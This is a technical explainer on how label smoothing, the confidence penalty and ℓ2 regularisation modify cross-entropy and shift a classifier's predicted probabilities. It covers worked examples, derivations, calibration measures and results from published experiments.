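# Label smoothing, confidence penalties and ℓ2 regularisation: what they add to cross-entropy and how they change predicted probabilities

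## Cross-entropy and the true conditional distribution

Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and ℓ2 regularisation are three common ways to modify the training of machine-learning classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Engineers usually train it by adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, to minimise a loss called cross-entropy, which is smallest on average when the returned probabilities equal the true ones. Each method amounts to adding a term to that loss. Label smoothing replaces part of every training label with an even spread over all labels, the confidence penalty lowers the loss for spread-out predictions, and ℓ2 regularisation penalises large weights or large scores. The extra term generally moves the minimum away from the true probabilities. Practitioners still add it because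 large networks trained on cross-entropy alone often return probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

### Labels, logits and softmax

The process that generates the data pairs each input x with one of K possible labels y. For a given x, each label has a certain probability, and the list of these K probabilities is the true conditional distribution, p. For example, if the possible labels are the digits 4, 9 and 7, a smudged handwritten digit might have p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the same smudge appeared a thousand times, its label would be 4 about 700 times.

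Real datasets contain many such cases. In *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show an MNIST digit labelled 4 that looks like a 9, and an ImageNet photograph that contains both a cauliflower and a pencil but is labelled only "cauliflower". Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that annotators also make plain mistakes. The distribution p describes the labels as annotators assign them, including the mistakes.

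A network does not output probabilities directly. It computes K unnormalised scores, the logits z, and the softmax function turns them into a distribution q:

q(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

With logits (4, 1, 0) for the smudged digit, softmax gives q = (0.936, 0.047, 0.017). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves q unchanged. Doubling every logit keeps the same class most probable but raises its probability to 0.997, so the scale of the logits controls how confident the output is. No finite logits give a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

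Many papers call p the class posterior, and some also use "posterior" for q. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, list this double use among the sources of confusion in this literature. Below, p is always the true conditional distribution and q is the learned posterior. Both are distributions over labels given an input, unlike the Bayesian posterior, which describes beliefs about a model's weights.

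### Why the minimum lies at the true distribution

For training, engineers write each label as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of the observed label and 0 elsewhere, so that a 4 becomes (1, 0, 0). The loss on one example is −log q(y), the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the label that occurred. For the output above it is 0.066 if the label is 4, 3.066 if it is 9 and 4.066 if it is 7 (all logarithms here are natural). Averaging over labels drawn from p gives the cross-entropy, or log loss:

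H(p, q) = −Σₖ p(k) log q(k)

In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.7 × 0.066 + 0.2 × 3.066 + 0.1 × 4.066 = 1.066. Using p for both distributions gives the entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k), which measures how unpredictable the label is. It is 0 when one label is certain and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K labels are equally likely. The smudged digit has entropy 0.802, against a maximum of log 3 = 1.099.

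The gap between the two quantities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Adding and subtracting log p(k) inside the sum shows this in one line:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k) + Σₖ p(k) log [p(k)/q(k)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Training cannot change H(p), which belongs to the data. It remains to show that the divergence is never negative. For any positive t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(k)/p(k) and summing over the labels with p(k) > 0,

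−KL(p‖q) = Σₖ p(k) log [q(k)/p(k)] ≤ Σₖ [q(k) − p(k)] ≤ 0

Equality requires q(k) = p(k) for every label that can occur. Since both distributions sum to 1, the remaining labels have probability 0 in both. If q gives probability 0 to a label that can occur, the expected loss is infinite. This result, known as Gibbs' inequality, makes q = p the only minimum of the expected loss at a given input.

Four possible outputs for the smudged digit compare as follows.

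| Output q for (4, 9, 7) | Expected log loss H(p, q) | Excess KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the true distribution | 0.802 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.887 | 0.085 |
| (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) | 1.066 | 0.264 |
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.099 | 0.297 |

The overconfident output gives the right label the highest probability, yet its log loss is nearly as high as that of a uniform guess. KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. For this output, KL(p‖q) is 0.264 and KL(q‖p) is 0.174, and only KL(p‖q) is the extra log loss.

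So far x has been fixed, but a training loss averages over inputs. If the model can output any distribution at any input, this average is smallest when the expected loss at each input is smallest. The population minimiser is the q that minimises expected loss given unlimited data and a fully flexible model. For cross-entropy, it equals p at almost every input. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) states that the model must be able to represent p, and that q then equals p at every input if both functions are continuous and every region of the input space has positive probability.

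The minimiser of cross-entropy is the conditional distribution of the *training* data, so it depends on how often each class appears there. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that must separate a signal from several kinds of background whose relative proportions are uncertain. If the training mix has the wrong proportions, the classifier can fit it perfectly and still give wrong probabilities in use.

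Statisticians call a loss proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the theory for forecasting, with scores as rewards instead of losses. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared distance between q and the one-hot label. Counting errors is proper but not strictly proper, since all predictions that rank the same label first have the same expected loss. Rewarding a forecaster with q(y), the probability given to what happened, is not proper, though it looks natural. For the smudged digit, the expected reward is 0.54 for reporting p and 0.7 for reporting (1, 0, 0), so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

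### Right labels, calibration and the true distribution

Discussions of whether a classifier's probabilities are "good" run together three different properties.

Choosing the right label requires only that the largest entry of q be in the same position as the largest entry of p. All the non-uniform outputs in the table meet this condition. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) note in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that strict properness is a stronger requirement on a loss than leading to the best label choice. Their example is the support vector machine, which can reach the best possible decisions even though its confidence scores need not be the true probabilities.

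Calibration concerns groups of predictions. In the version that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs where its chosen label has confidence 0.8, that label is correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level. Stricter versions require agreement for each class separately, or for all inputs that receive the same full vector q. The usual measure of departure from calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the size of the bins:

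ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If 60 of 100 predictions have average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, and the other 40 have confidence and accuracy both at 0.65, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe binned estimates of calibration error, like this one, as biased and inconsistent. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, write that even the idealised quantity, without bins, is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the predictions can change it a lot.

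Matching p at each input is a much stronger condition than calibration. Suppose that 50% of all digits are 4s, 30% are 9s and 20% are 7s, and that a classifier ignores the image and always outputs these base rates, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It always chooses 4, with confidence 0.5, and is right half the time. It is calibrated even in the strictest sense, and its ECE is 0 apart from sampling error, but its output carries no information about the image. For a digit that is unmistakably a 9, its log loss is 1.204, whereas the true distribution would have a log loss of 0. Meteorologists call this kind of prediction a climatological forecast. An example is a forecast for the Fourth of July in Seattle that repeats the historical record for that date. Gneiting and Raftery observe that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability widely.

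A classifier can be calibrated and have the best possible accuracy even when q differs from p. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a two-class classifier that has both properties but gives the wrong probability at every input. This is possible because calibration only requires the probabilities to be right on average. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.7 for a group of inputs, half of which have a true probability of 0.6 and half of 0.8. The group's average is 0.7, so calibration holds, and the output and the true probabilities are all above 0.5, so the decisions are optimal.

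The same authors use a decomposition that locates the error. Write c for the average of p over all inputs that receive the same output q. The expected log loss is then

E[KL(c‖q)] + E[KL(p‖c)] + E[H(p)]

where the averages run over inputs. The term KL(c‖q) is the calibration part. The term KL(p‖c), the grouping loss, comes from inputs that share an output but differ in their true probabilities, and H(p) is the randomness that no classifier can remove. For the base-rate classifier the calibration part is zero and all the avoidable loss is grouping loss. ECE responds only to the gap between c and q, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that q is close to p. Held-out log loss registers both kinds of error, which makes it the better instrument for comparing two classifiers on the same data. But it includes the unknown H(p), and so a single value does not reveal how far from p a classifier still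 is.

### What a network learns from one label per input

A real training set is finite and normally contains each input once, with one label. Training reduces the average of −log q(y) over those n examples. If the smudged digit appears once with the label 4, its loss term does not reflect the chance that the label could have been 9. A network flexible enough to treat every input separately can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero by pushing the probability of each observed label towards 1.

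The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is q minus the one-hot label. With q = (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and the label 4, it is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017), so a training step raises the logit for 4 and lowers the other two, even though 0.936 is already above the true probability. The gradient vanishes only in the limit q = (1, 0, 0), which requires infinitely large gaps between the logit for 4 and the other two. If the same image appeared a thousand times with labels in the proportions of p, the average gradient would be q − p, and training would settle at q = p.

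In practice, a classifier cannot treat every input separately, because similar images share weights and one image's label constrains the prediction for another. How much this protects against overfitting depends on the size of the model relative to the data. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) gives an extreme case with only three labels, a family of hypotheses in which some wrong hypothesis has a lower cross-entropy on the sample than the true one whenever the sampled inputs are all distinct.

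Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analyse logistic regression, a two-class classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the input's features. In their set-up, the true probabilities follow exactly this form, and the labels remain random given the features. When there are at least as many effective features as examples, some choice of weights classifies the whole training set correctly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, then makes them grow without bound. As they grow, the log loss on new data goes to infinity, and the expected squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities stays above a fixed positive level. This happens even though the loss is strictly proper and the model can represent the true probabilities. With a well-chosen early stopping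 time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. The proof uses the true weights to choose that time, so it shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

Deep networks behave in a similar way. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising the network's confidence. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its probabilities got worse and the log loss on test images began to rise, even though the test error fell from 29% to 27%. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports the same late rise in test log loss, along with a rise in ECE, for a 50-layer network on the ten-class set CIFAR-10, and attributes the growing confidence to growth in the weights and hence in the logits.

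These experiments used many passes over a modest training set, which affects calibration. Berta and colleagues point out that large models trained on their pre-training data only once tend to be approximately calibrated. The theory above suggests this is because, when every example is new, each step follows, on average, the slope of the population loss, whose minimum is at p. Fine-tuning such a model with repeated passes over a smaller data set often makes it overconfident.

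## Label smoothing as cross-entropy plus a divergence term

Label smoothing changes the training labels but not the network. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced it in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), while improving the Inception image classifiers on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They expected two problems from one-hot labels, because cross-entropy with these labels keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others. A network that learns to give every training label its full probability may not generalise to new images. A network with very large gaps between its logits also adapts slowly, because each component of the gradient with respect to the logits lies between −1 and 1.

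Their remedy was to train on a mixture of the one-hot label and the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K labels probability 1/K. For an example with observed label y, the smoothed label s is

s(k) = (1 − ε) · 1[k = y] + ε/K

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the observed label and 0 for the others. With ε = 0.1, the smudged digit labelled 4 gets the target (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) instead of (1, 0, 0). On ImageNet, the same ε lowered the share of images whose most probable label was wrong from 23.1% to 22.8%. The share whose correct label was missing from the top five fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. These are small gains, and both concern the choice of label, not the accuracy of the probabilities. Szegedy and colleagues themselves remarked that less confidence may be undesirable if the aim is to maximise the likelihood of the training labels.

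### From smoothed labels to a penalty

The loss on one example is now the cross-entropy between s and q. Because cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, the two parts of s separate:

H(s, q) = −Σₖ s(k) log q(k) = (1 − ε) · [−log q(y)] + ε · H(u, q)

The first bracket is the ordinary loss. The identity H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q) holds for any pair of distributions, so H(u, q) equals H(u) + KL(u‖q), and the entropy of the uniform distribution is log K. Substituting gives

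H(s, q) = (1 − ε) · [−log q(y)] + ε · KL(u‖q) + ε log K

The last term does not depend on the network. Dropping it and dividing by 1 − ε leaves

−log q(y) + β · KL(u‖q), with β = ε/(1 − ε)

Label smoothing is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution. The penalty's weight β is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1 and 1 at ε = 0.5.

For the output q = (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) from the previous section and the label 4, the ordinary loss is 0.066 and the divergence KL(u‖q) is 1.301. The smoothed loss is 0.9 × 0.066 + 0.1 × 1.301 + 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.299. The divergence term contributes 0.130 of this, more than twice the 0.059 from the ordinary loss. KL(u‖q) contains the average of −log q(k) over all labels, so one label with a tiny probability can dominate it, and it is infinite if any label has probability 0.

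Dividing by 1 − ε does not move the minimum, but it makes every gradient 1/(1 − ε) times as large. Switching between the two forms therefore changes the effective step size by about 11% at ε = 0.1. It also changes the balance between these terms and any other penalty in the loss.

The conversion helps in reading the literature because some researchers tune β and others ε. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, tuned β on three translation tasks. Their best models with this penalty had β of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.69, which correspond to ε of 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41, well above the customary 0.1. They chose these values for translation quality, so the results don't show which ε gives the best probabilities.

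The widely read *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) prints the penalty with the wrong sign. It gives the loss as the negative log-likelihood *minus* KL(u‖q), with no weight on the divergence. The accompanying sentence describes adding the divergence, so the minus is probably a misprint. As printed, the formula would reward overconfidence without limit, because the loss would fall towards minus infinity as the probability of any wrong label approached 0. Meister and colleagues print the term with a plus, as the derivation requires. They also show that reversing the arguments, to KL(q‖u), gives the confidence penalty.

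### A finite gap between logits

The gradient of the smoothed loss with respect to the logits is q − s. It vanishes when q = s, and softmax can reach this point with finite logits because no entry of s is 0. Under softmax, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At the minimum, the logit of the observed label therefore exceeds every other logit by

z(y) − z(k) = log [(1 − ε + ε/K) / (ε/K)] = log [1 + K(1 − ε)/ε]

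With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1 this is log 9,001, or about 9.1. The corresponding gap under plain cross-entropy is infinite.

A gap of 9.1 gives the observed label a probability of only 0.90. The gap is large because the other 999 labels share the remaining 0.10, so each needs a logit low enough to reduce its probability to 0.0001. The minimum loss is now the entropy of s, about 1.01 here, rather than zero, so a training loss computed on smoothed labels is not comparable with an ordinary log loss.

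For the smudged digit, the gradient is now (0.003, 0.013, −0.016), compared with (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017) for the one-hot label. A training step now slightly lowers the logit for 4 instead of raising it. It also lowers the logit for 9 and raises the one for 7, although 9 is twice as likely as 7 under the true distribution. The smoothed label gives all wrong labels the same target, so any resemblance between a particular 4 and a 9 is treated as an error. Only other examples, such as similar smudges labelled 9, can counteract this.

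Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) showed this effect in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* by projecting the activations that feed a network's last layer onto a plane through three classes. In networks trained on one-hot labels, each class formed a broad cloud. With smoothing, the training images gathered in tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. Toy poodles and miniature poodles, two ImageNet classes that are hard to tell apart, lay along an arc instead of forming two clusters, at an equal distance from an unrelated class, the tench (a fish). Without smoothing, the images varied continuously between tench and poodle, and smoothing virtually erased that variation.

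A real network cannot put every example exactly at its target, because all examples share the same weights. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, study the resulting compromise in linear classifiers and treat label smoothing as one of a family of penalties on the logits. Each of these penalties gives every example a finite optimal logit, and training then clusters the logits as tightly as possible around that value.

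### Smoothing as random relabelling

Szegedy and colleagues also gave a second reading of the same formula. Suppose that, each time an example comes up in training, one keeps its label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise replaces it with a label drawn from u. The draw can return the original label, so the label survives with probability 1 − ε + ε/K, and each other label appears with probability ε/K. These are the entries of s. The expected loss over the replacements is

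Σₖ s(k) · [−log q(k)] = H(s, q)

which is the smoothed loss. Label smoothing thus computes in one step the average over all possible replacements.

Label smoothing biases predictions by changing the distribution that the network estimates. Cross-entropy is still strictly proper, but the network now estimates the conditional distribution of labels after the random replacement. For an input with uncertain labels, this distribution is a mixture of p and u.

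In *DisturbLabel*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) actually replaced labels at random, drawing new ones in every training step. This gives the same expected gradient as smoothed labels. In their experiments with a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, random replacement clearly improved accuracy, while fixed smoothed labels gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary training. Noise around the average gradient also affects where training ends up, so two procedures with the same average gradient can produce different results. Xie and colleagues compared random replacement to training many networks on differently corrupted data and averaging them.

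Their finding does not hold for every task. On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection for testing language models, Pereyra and colleagues compared both procedures by perplexity, the exponential of the log loss per word (lower is better). Random replacement reached a test perplexity of 77.7 and smoothing reached 76.6. Neither experiment contradicts the equivalence, which is exact for the expected loss at fixed weights but does not show which procedure trains the better network.

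### Where the probability goes

The formula above spreads ε over all K labels, including the observed one. Some software spreads it over the K − 1 others, so the observed label keeps 1 − ε. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (Li, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2020) gives the conversion between the two conventions: a rate ε spread over all K labels produces the same targets as a rate α = ε(K − 1)/K spread over the K − 1 others. For a nominal rate of 0.1, the targets and gaps are as follows.

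| Classes K | Observed label's target, spread over K | Logit gap | Observed label's target, spread over K − 1 | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.9001 | 9.1 | 0.9000 | 9.1 |

Whether smoothing spreads probability over all labels or only the incorrect ones matters for two-class problems but hardly at all for large label sets. With two classes, giving the incorrect label a probability of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.2 in the original formula, so the penalty weight β is 0.25 rather than the 0.11 given by ε = 0.1.

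PyTorch follows the original formula. So does the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a paper describing a library for machine learning with uncertainty estimates, which fixes ε at 0.1. The sequence-modelling toolkit fairseq once divided ε by K, but its current code divides it by K − 1. In one appendix, Beck and colleagues use targets of 1 − ε and ε for two classes, but divide ε by K when there are more. When K is small, a paper that reports ε therefore needs to state which convention it uses.

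Label smoothing can also use a distribution other than the uniform one. Szegedy and colleagues proposed using the overall frequencies of the labels, but used the uniform distribution in their experiments. With frequencies r in place of u, the same derivation gives the penalty KL(r‖q), which pulls predictions towards the base rates. With the digits' base rates of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a 4 gets the target (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) at ε = 0.1. The gap to 9 is then 3.5 and the gap to 7 is 3.9. The two wrong classes now get different probabilities, but those probabilities are the same for every image of a 4.

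Smoothing with label frequencies instead of a uniform distribution is most obviously appealing in language tasks, where a few words are very common and most are rare. Pereyra and colleagues tested it under the name unigram smoothing and found little difference. On the Penn Treebank, test perplexity was 76.3 with label frequencies and 76.6 with the uniform distribution, but validation perplexity was slightly worse with label frequencies, at 79.1 against 78.9. In English-to-German translation, label frequencies scored 23.57 and uniform 23.52 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. That difference is within the variation between training runs. Meister and colleagues cite other work in which label frequencies, or similarity in meaning to the correct word, did better than uniform.

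### The information-bottleneck reading

Müller and colleagues' clusters suggest that smoothing makes a network discard information about its input. They tested this by estimating mutual information, I(X;T), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about T. Here X was the identity of an image, drawn from 600 training images of airplanes and dogs, and T was the difference between the two logits. The mutual information rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing, to slightly above log 2, the value at which the logit difference indicates only the image's class.

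The loss of information affects distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". In one MNIST experiment, training the teacher with smoothing lowered its test error from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised the student's from 0.74% to 0.91%. Müller and colleagues suggested a link to the information bottleneck, a principle for learning compressed descriptions of data.

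Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, worked the link out. The principle asks for a representation T of the input X that keeps as much information as possible about the label Y while keeping at most a fixed amount about X:

maximise I(T;Y) subject to I(X;T) ≤ r

Plotting the highest achievable I(T;Y) against the limit r gives a curve. Kudo takes T to be a label drawn from the classifier's output q. He assumes that the training set contains no identical inputs with different labels, and that the model can output any distribution at each training input.

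Under these assumptions, the smoothed loss is smallest when q = s at every training input. Since s depends on the input only through its observed label, T contains no information about X beyond what Y contains, and I(X;T) = I(T;Y). By the data-processing inequality, no representation computed from X can have I(T;Y) greater than I(X;T), so label smoothing lies on the curve. As ε goes from 0 to 1, it moves along the curve from full information about the label to none. With ten equally common classes, T keeps 1.80 of a possible 2.30 nats of information at ε = 0.1, and 0.63 at ε = 0.5. Kudo confirmed the result on the training sets of CIFAR-10 and Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs in 102 classes.

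The optimality is a weak property, because any output that depends only on the training label satisfies the same equality, even one that equals the label part of the time and a constant otherwise. Kudo acknowledges that trivial solutions of this kind exist at every level of compression. Plain cross-entropy is also on the curve, at the end where T keeps all the information about the label. At its ideal minimum, label smoothing therefore removes information about the label from the output, which has no surplus information about the input left to remove.

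The first assumption also ignores the uncertainty that p describes. If each input has one label, the training data look deterministic, and the theorem applies to those data rather than to the process that generated them. Kudo examined inputs with more than one label using CIFAR-10H, for which several people labelled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Optimising the bottleneck objective directly over a table of output probabilities gave better solutions than uniform smoothing. Kudo attributes this to the uniform distribution ignoring similarity between classes, which was also the problem with the gradient for the smudged digit.

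The bottleneck interpretation adds little to what the divergence form shows about predicted probabilities, since that form already gives s as their target. It does offer a hypothesis about which features a network will ignore. Kudo tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 images partly covered by irrelevant handwritten digits. A second classifier, trained to read the digit from the activations before the last layer, did much worse when the first network had been trained with label smoothing. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 labels did not noticeably improve. The theorem does not guarantee this internal effect because it covers only the output, and Kudo notes that a network could compress its output while its hidden layers keep redundant information.

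## The confidence penalty and its relation to label smoothing

Label smoothing gives the network a softer target. The confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues keeps the one-hot label and instead lowers the loss when the network spreads out its probability. On one example the loss is

−log q(y) − β H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the output and β sets the strength. For the smudged digit labelled 4, the overconfident output (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) has entropy 0.274, so at β = 0.1 its loss falls from 0.066 to 0.038.

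### An idea from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its policy is a probability distribution over actions. If the policy concentrates on one action too early, the program stops trying the others and may never find a better one. Rewarding high entropy delays this concentration. Pereyra and colleagues trace the technique to Williams and Peng (1991) and credit Mnih and colleagues (2016) with showing that it improves performance. Miller and colleagues had also used an entropy term in supervised learning in 1996 to train small networks, but its benefit shrank quickly once a network had more than eight hidden units.

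The gradient of the entropy with respect to a logit has a simple form:

∂H(q)/∂z(k) = q(k) · [−log q(k) − H(q)]

The bracket is the difference between −log q(k), the loss if label k occurs, and its average over q, which is the entropy. The penalty therefore lowers the logits of labels with above-average log-probability and raises the rest. For the overconfident output, the entropy gradient is (−0.195, 0.130, 0.065). For the logit of 4, the log loss has a gradient of −0.064, which pushes the logit up, and the penalty adds 0.195β, which pushes it down. The two cancel at β = 0.33. With a smaller β, training keeps raising the network's confidence from this point.

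Under the confidence penalty, the gap between the observed label's logit and the others cannot grow forever. Let Δ be the average gap, weighted by the other labels' probabilities. The log loss has gradient −(1 − q(y)) with respect to the observed label's logit, and the penalty adds β · q(y) · Δ · (1 − q(y)). The two terms cancel when β · q(y) · Δ = 1, so the gap stops growing at roughly 1/β if q(y) is close to 1. Like label smoothing, the confidence penalty thus replaces the infinite logits of plain cross-entropy with finite ones.

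Reinforcement learning needs high entropy most at the start, during exploration. Supervised training needs fast learning at the start and protection from overfitting near the end. Pereyra and colleagues therefore suggested either increasing β during training or penalising only outputs whose entropy is below a threshold Γ:

−log q(y) + β · max(0, Γ − H(q))

They print a minus sign before β here, which must be a misprint, because it would reward an output whose entropy is below the threshold for becoming more confident. The threshold seemed to speed up convergence in early trials, but the simple penalty did about as well in most of their experiments, so they mainly used that.

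The threshold helps keep predicted probabilities accurate. If the true distribution p at some input has entropy above Γ, predicting p incurs no penalty, so p still minimises the expected loss there. The smudged digit's true distribution has entropy 0.802, so a threshold of 0.5 would not bias its prediction. The penalty would bias predictions only for inputs whose true distribution has entropy below 0.5.

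### What the order of the arguments changes

The divergence of the output from the uniform distribution is

KL(q‖u) = Σₖ q(k) log [q(k)/(1/K)] = log K − H(q)

so that

−β H(q) = β · KL(q‖u) − β log K

The last term is a constant, so subtracting β times the entropy is the same as adding β · KL(q‖u). Label smoothing adds β · KL(u‖q), so the two methods differ only in the order of the KL divergence's arguments.

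KL(u‖q) gives every label the same weight, so it grows without limit as any probability approaches 0. In KL(q‖u), each label has weight q(k), so a label with almost no probability contributes almost nothing. Since entropy is never negative, KL(q‖u) cannot exceed log K, which is 1.099 for three labels.

| Output q | KL(u‖q), label smoothing | KL(q‖u), confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.009 | 0.010 |
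| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.511 | 0.460 |
| (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) | 1.301 | 0.824 |
| (0.49995, 0.49995, 0.0001) | 2.434 | 0.405 |
| (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 5.042 | 1.097 |
| (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 1.099 |

The two penalties are almost equal when the output is near uniform, and they diverge as it becomes more extreme. The fourth output, an example from Meister and colleagues, splits nearly all its probability between two labels and leaves almost none for the third. Label smoothing penalises it almost twice as much as the overconfident output above it, while the confidence penalty penalises it half as much. Label smoothing mainly discourages a network from giving any label a probability near zero, whereas the confidence penalty discourages it from concentrating probability on a few labels.

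The gradients differ in the same way. For the overconfident output, the label-smoothing penalty pushes up the logit for 7 slightly more than the logit for 9 (0.316β against 0.287β), because 7 has the lower probability. The confidence penalty pushes up the logit for 9 twice as much as the logit for 7 (0.130β against 0.065β), so it disturbs the network's learned ranking of the wrong labels less.

The order also matters for the information-bottleneck reading. Kudo notes that the average of KL(q‖u) over inputs is an upper bound on I(X;T), the information that a label T drawn from the output carries about the input X. The bound exceeds I(X;T) by the divergence of the average prediction from the uniform distribution. The base-rate classifier always outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so its I(X;T) is zero, but its penalty is still 0.069. The confidence penalty therefore limits information and also pulls the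 average prediction towards the uniform distribution.

### A family containing both penalties

Meister and colleagues joined the two penalties through the skew-Jensen divergence, which compares u and q with a mixture of them. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the mixture m = (1 − α)u + αq. With negative entropy as its generating function, the divergence is

J_α(u‖q) = KL(u‖m)/α + KL(q‖m)/(1 − α)

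As α approaches 0, m approaches u, the first term vanishes and the second becomes KL(q‖u), the confidence penalty. As α approaches 1, m approaches q and the formula reduces to KL(u‖q), the label smoothing penalty. At α = 1/2 the formula gives four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric in u and q.

For any α below 1, the mixture gives every label a probability of at least (1 − α)/K, so the divergence stays finite even if q assigns some labels zero probability. At α = 1/2, for example, the output (1, 0, 0) has a penalty of 1.27. Label smoothing is the only member of the family whose penalty is infinite when a label has zero probability. Meister and colleagues consider this a defect in language generation, where most of the thousands of words in a model's vocabulary are impossible at any given point.

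Softmax never outputs an exact zero, but label smoothing and the confidence penalty differ in how small the probabilities become. In translation models with nearly equal entropy, Meister and colleagues found that 38% of words had a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000) with label smoothing, against 54% with the confidence penalty. Below e⁻¹⁵ (about 1 in 3.3 million), the shares were 0.0% and 0.7%. Label smoothing discourages extremely small probabilities because it gives every wrong word a positive target, which is 1 in 100,000 with 10,000 words and ε = 0.1.

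### Is label smoothing special?

Pereyra and colleagues found that neither label smoothing nor the confidence penalty was consistently better. The confidence penalty had a slightly lower test error on CIFAR-10, 6.77% against 6.89%, and also did better on language modelling. Smoothing was better at speech recognition. On recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal, it cut the word error rate from 14.2% to 11.3%, while the confidence penalty cut it to 12.7%. Smoothing was also better at translation, by about 0.1 BLEU, but they tried only three values of β.

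Meister and colleagues ran a finer search, training translation models with many combinations of α and β and choosing among them on validation data. They concluded that with a well-tuned weight "there is nothing special about label smoothing". The table gives test BLEU for their Transformer models, with β and the normalised entropy in parentheses. The normalised entropy is the average entropy of the model's next-word distributions divided by the maximum possible entropy, which is the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

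| Task | No penalty | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Smoothing, tuned | Confidence penalty, tuned | Best intermediate α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT'14, German to English | 31.1 (0, 0.11) | 31.3 (0.11, 0.23) | 31.7 (0.35, 0.38) | 31.6 (0.28, 0.55) | 32.0 (0.65, 0.47), α = 0.7 |
| IWSLT'14, German to English | 35.7 (0, 0.10) | 36.9 (0.11, 0.18) | 37.2 (0.50, 0.40) | 37.5 (0.76, 0.81) | 37.5 (1.00, 0.56), α = 0.5 |
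| TED talks, French to English | 35.2 (0, 0.15) | 36.5 (0.11, 0.18) | 37.5 (0.69, 0.47) | 37.4 (0.95, 0.86) | 37.6 (0.52, 0.37), α = 0.85 |
| TED talks, Japanese to English | 13.8 (0, 0.19) | 15.2 (0.11, 0.27) | 16.2 (0.96, 0.61) | 15.9 (0.65, 0.80) | 15.9 (1.70, 0.76), α = 0.42 |

The standard deviation of BLEU scores across random seeds was typically below 0.1 and always below 0.16. The confidence penalty's 0.3 lead on IWSLT'14 and label smoothing's 0.3 lead on Japanese are therefore probably real, while the differences on the other two tasks are within the variation between seeds. Tuning the weight mattered more than the choice of penalty, since tuned smoothing scored 0.4 to 1.0 BLEU higher than smoothing with the customary ε = 0.1 on three of the four tasks. The two penalties also did equally well at summarising news articles, where both raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference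 summaries, from 40.5 to 40.9.

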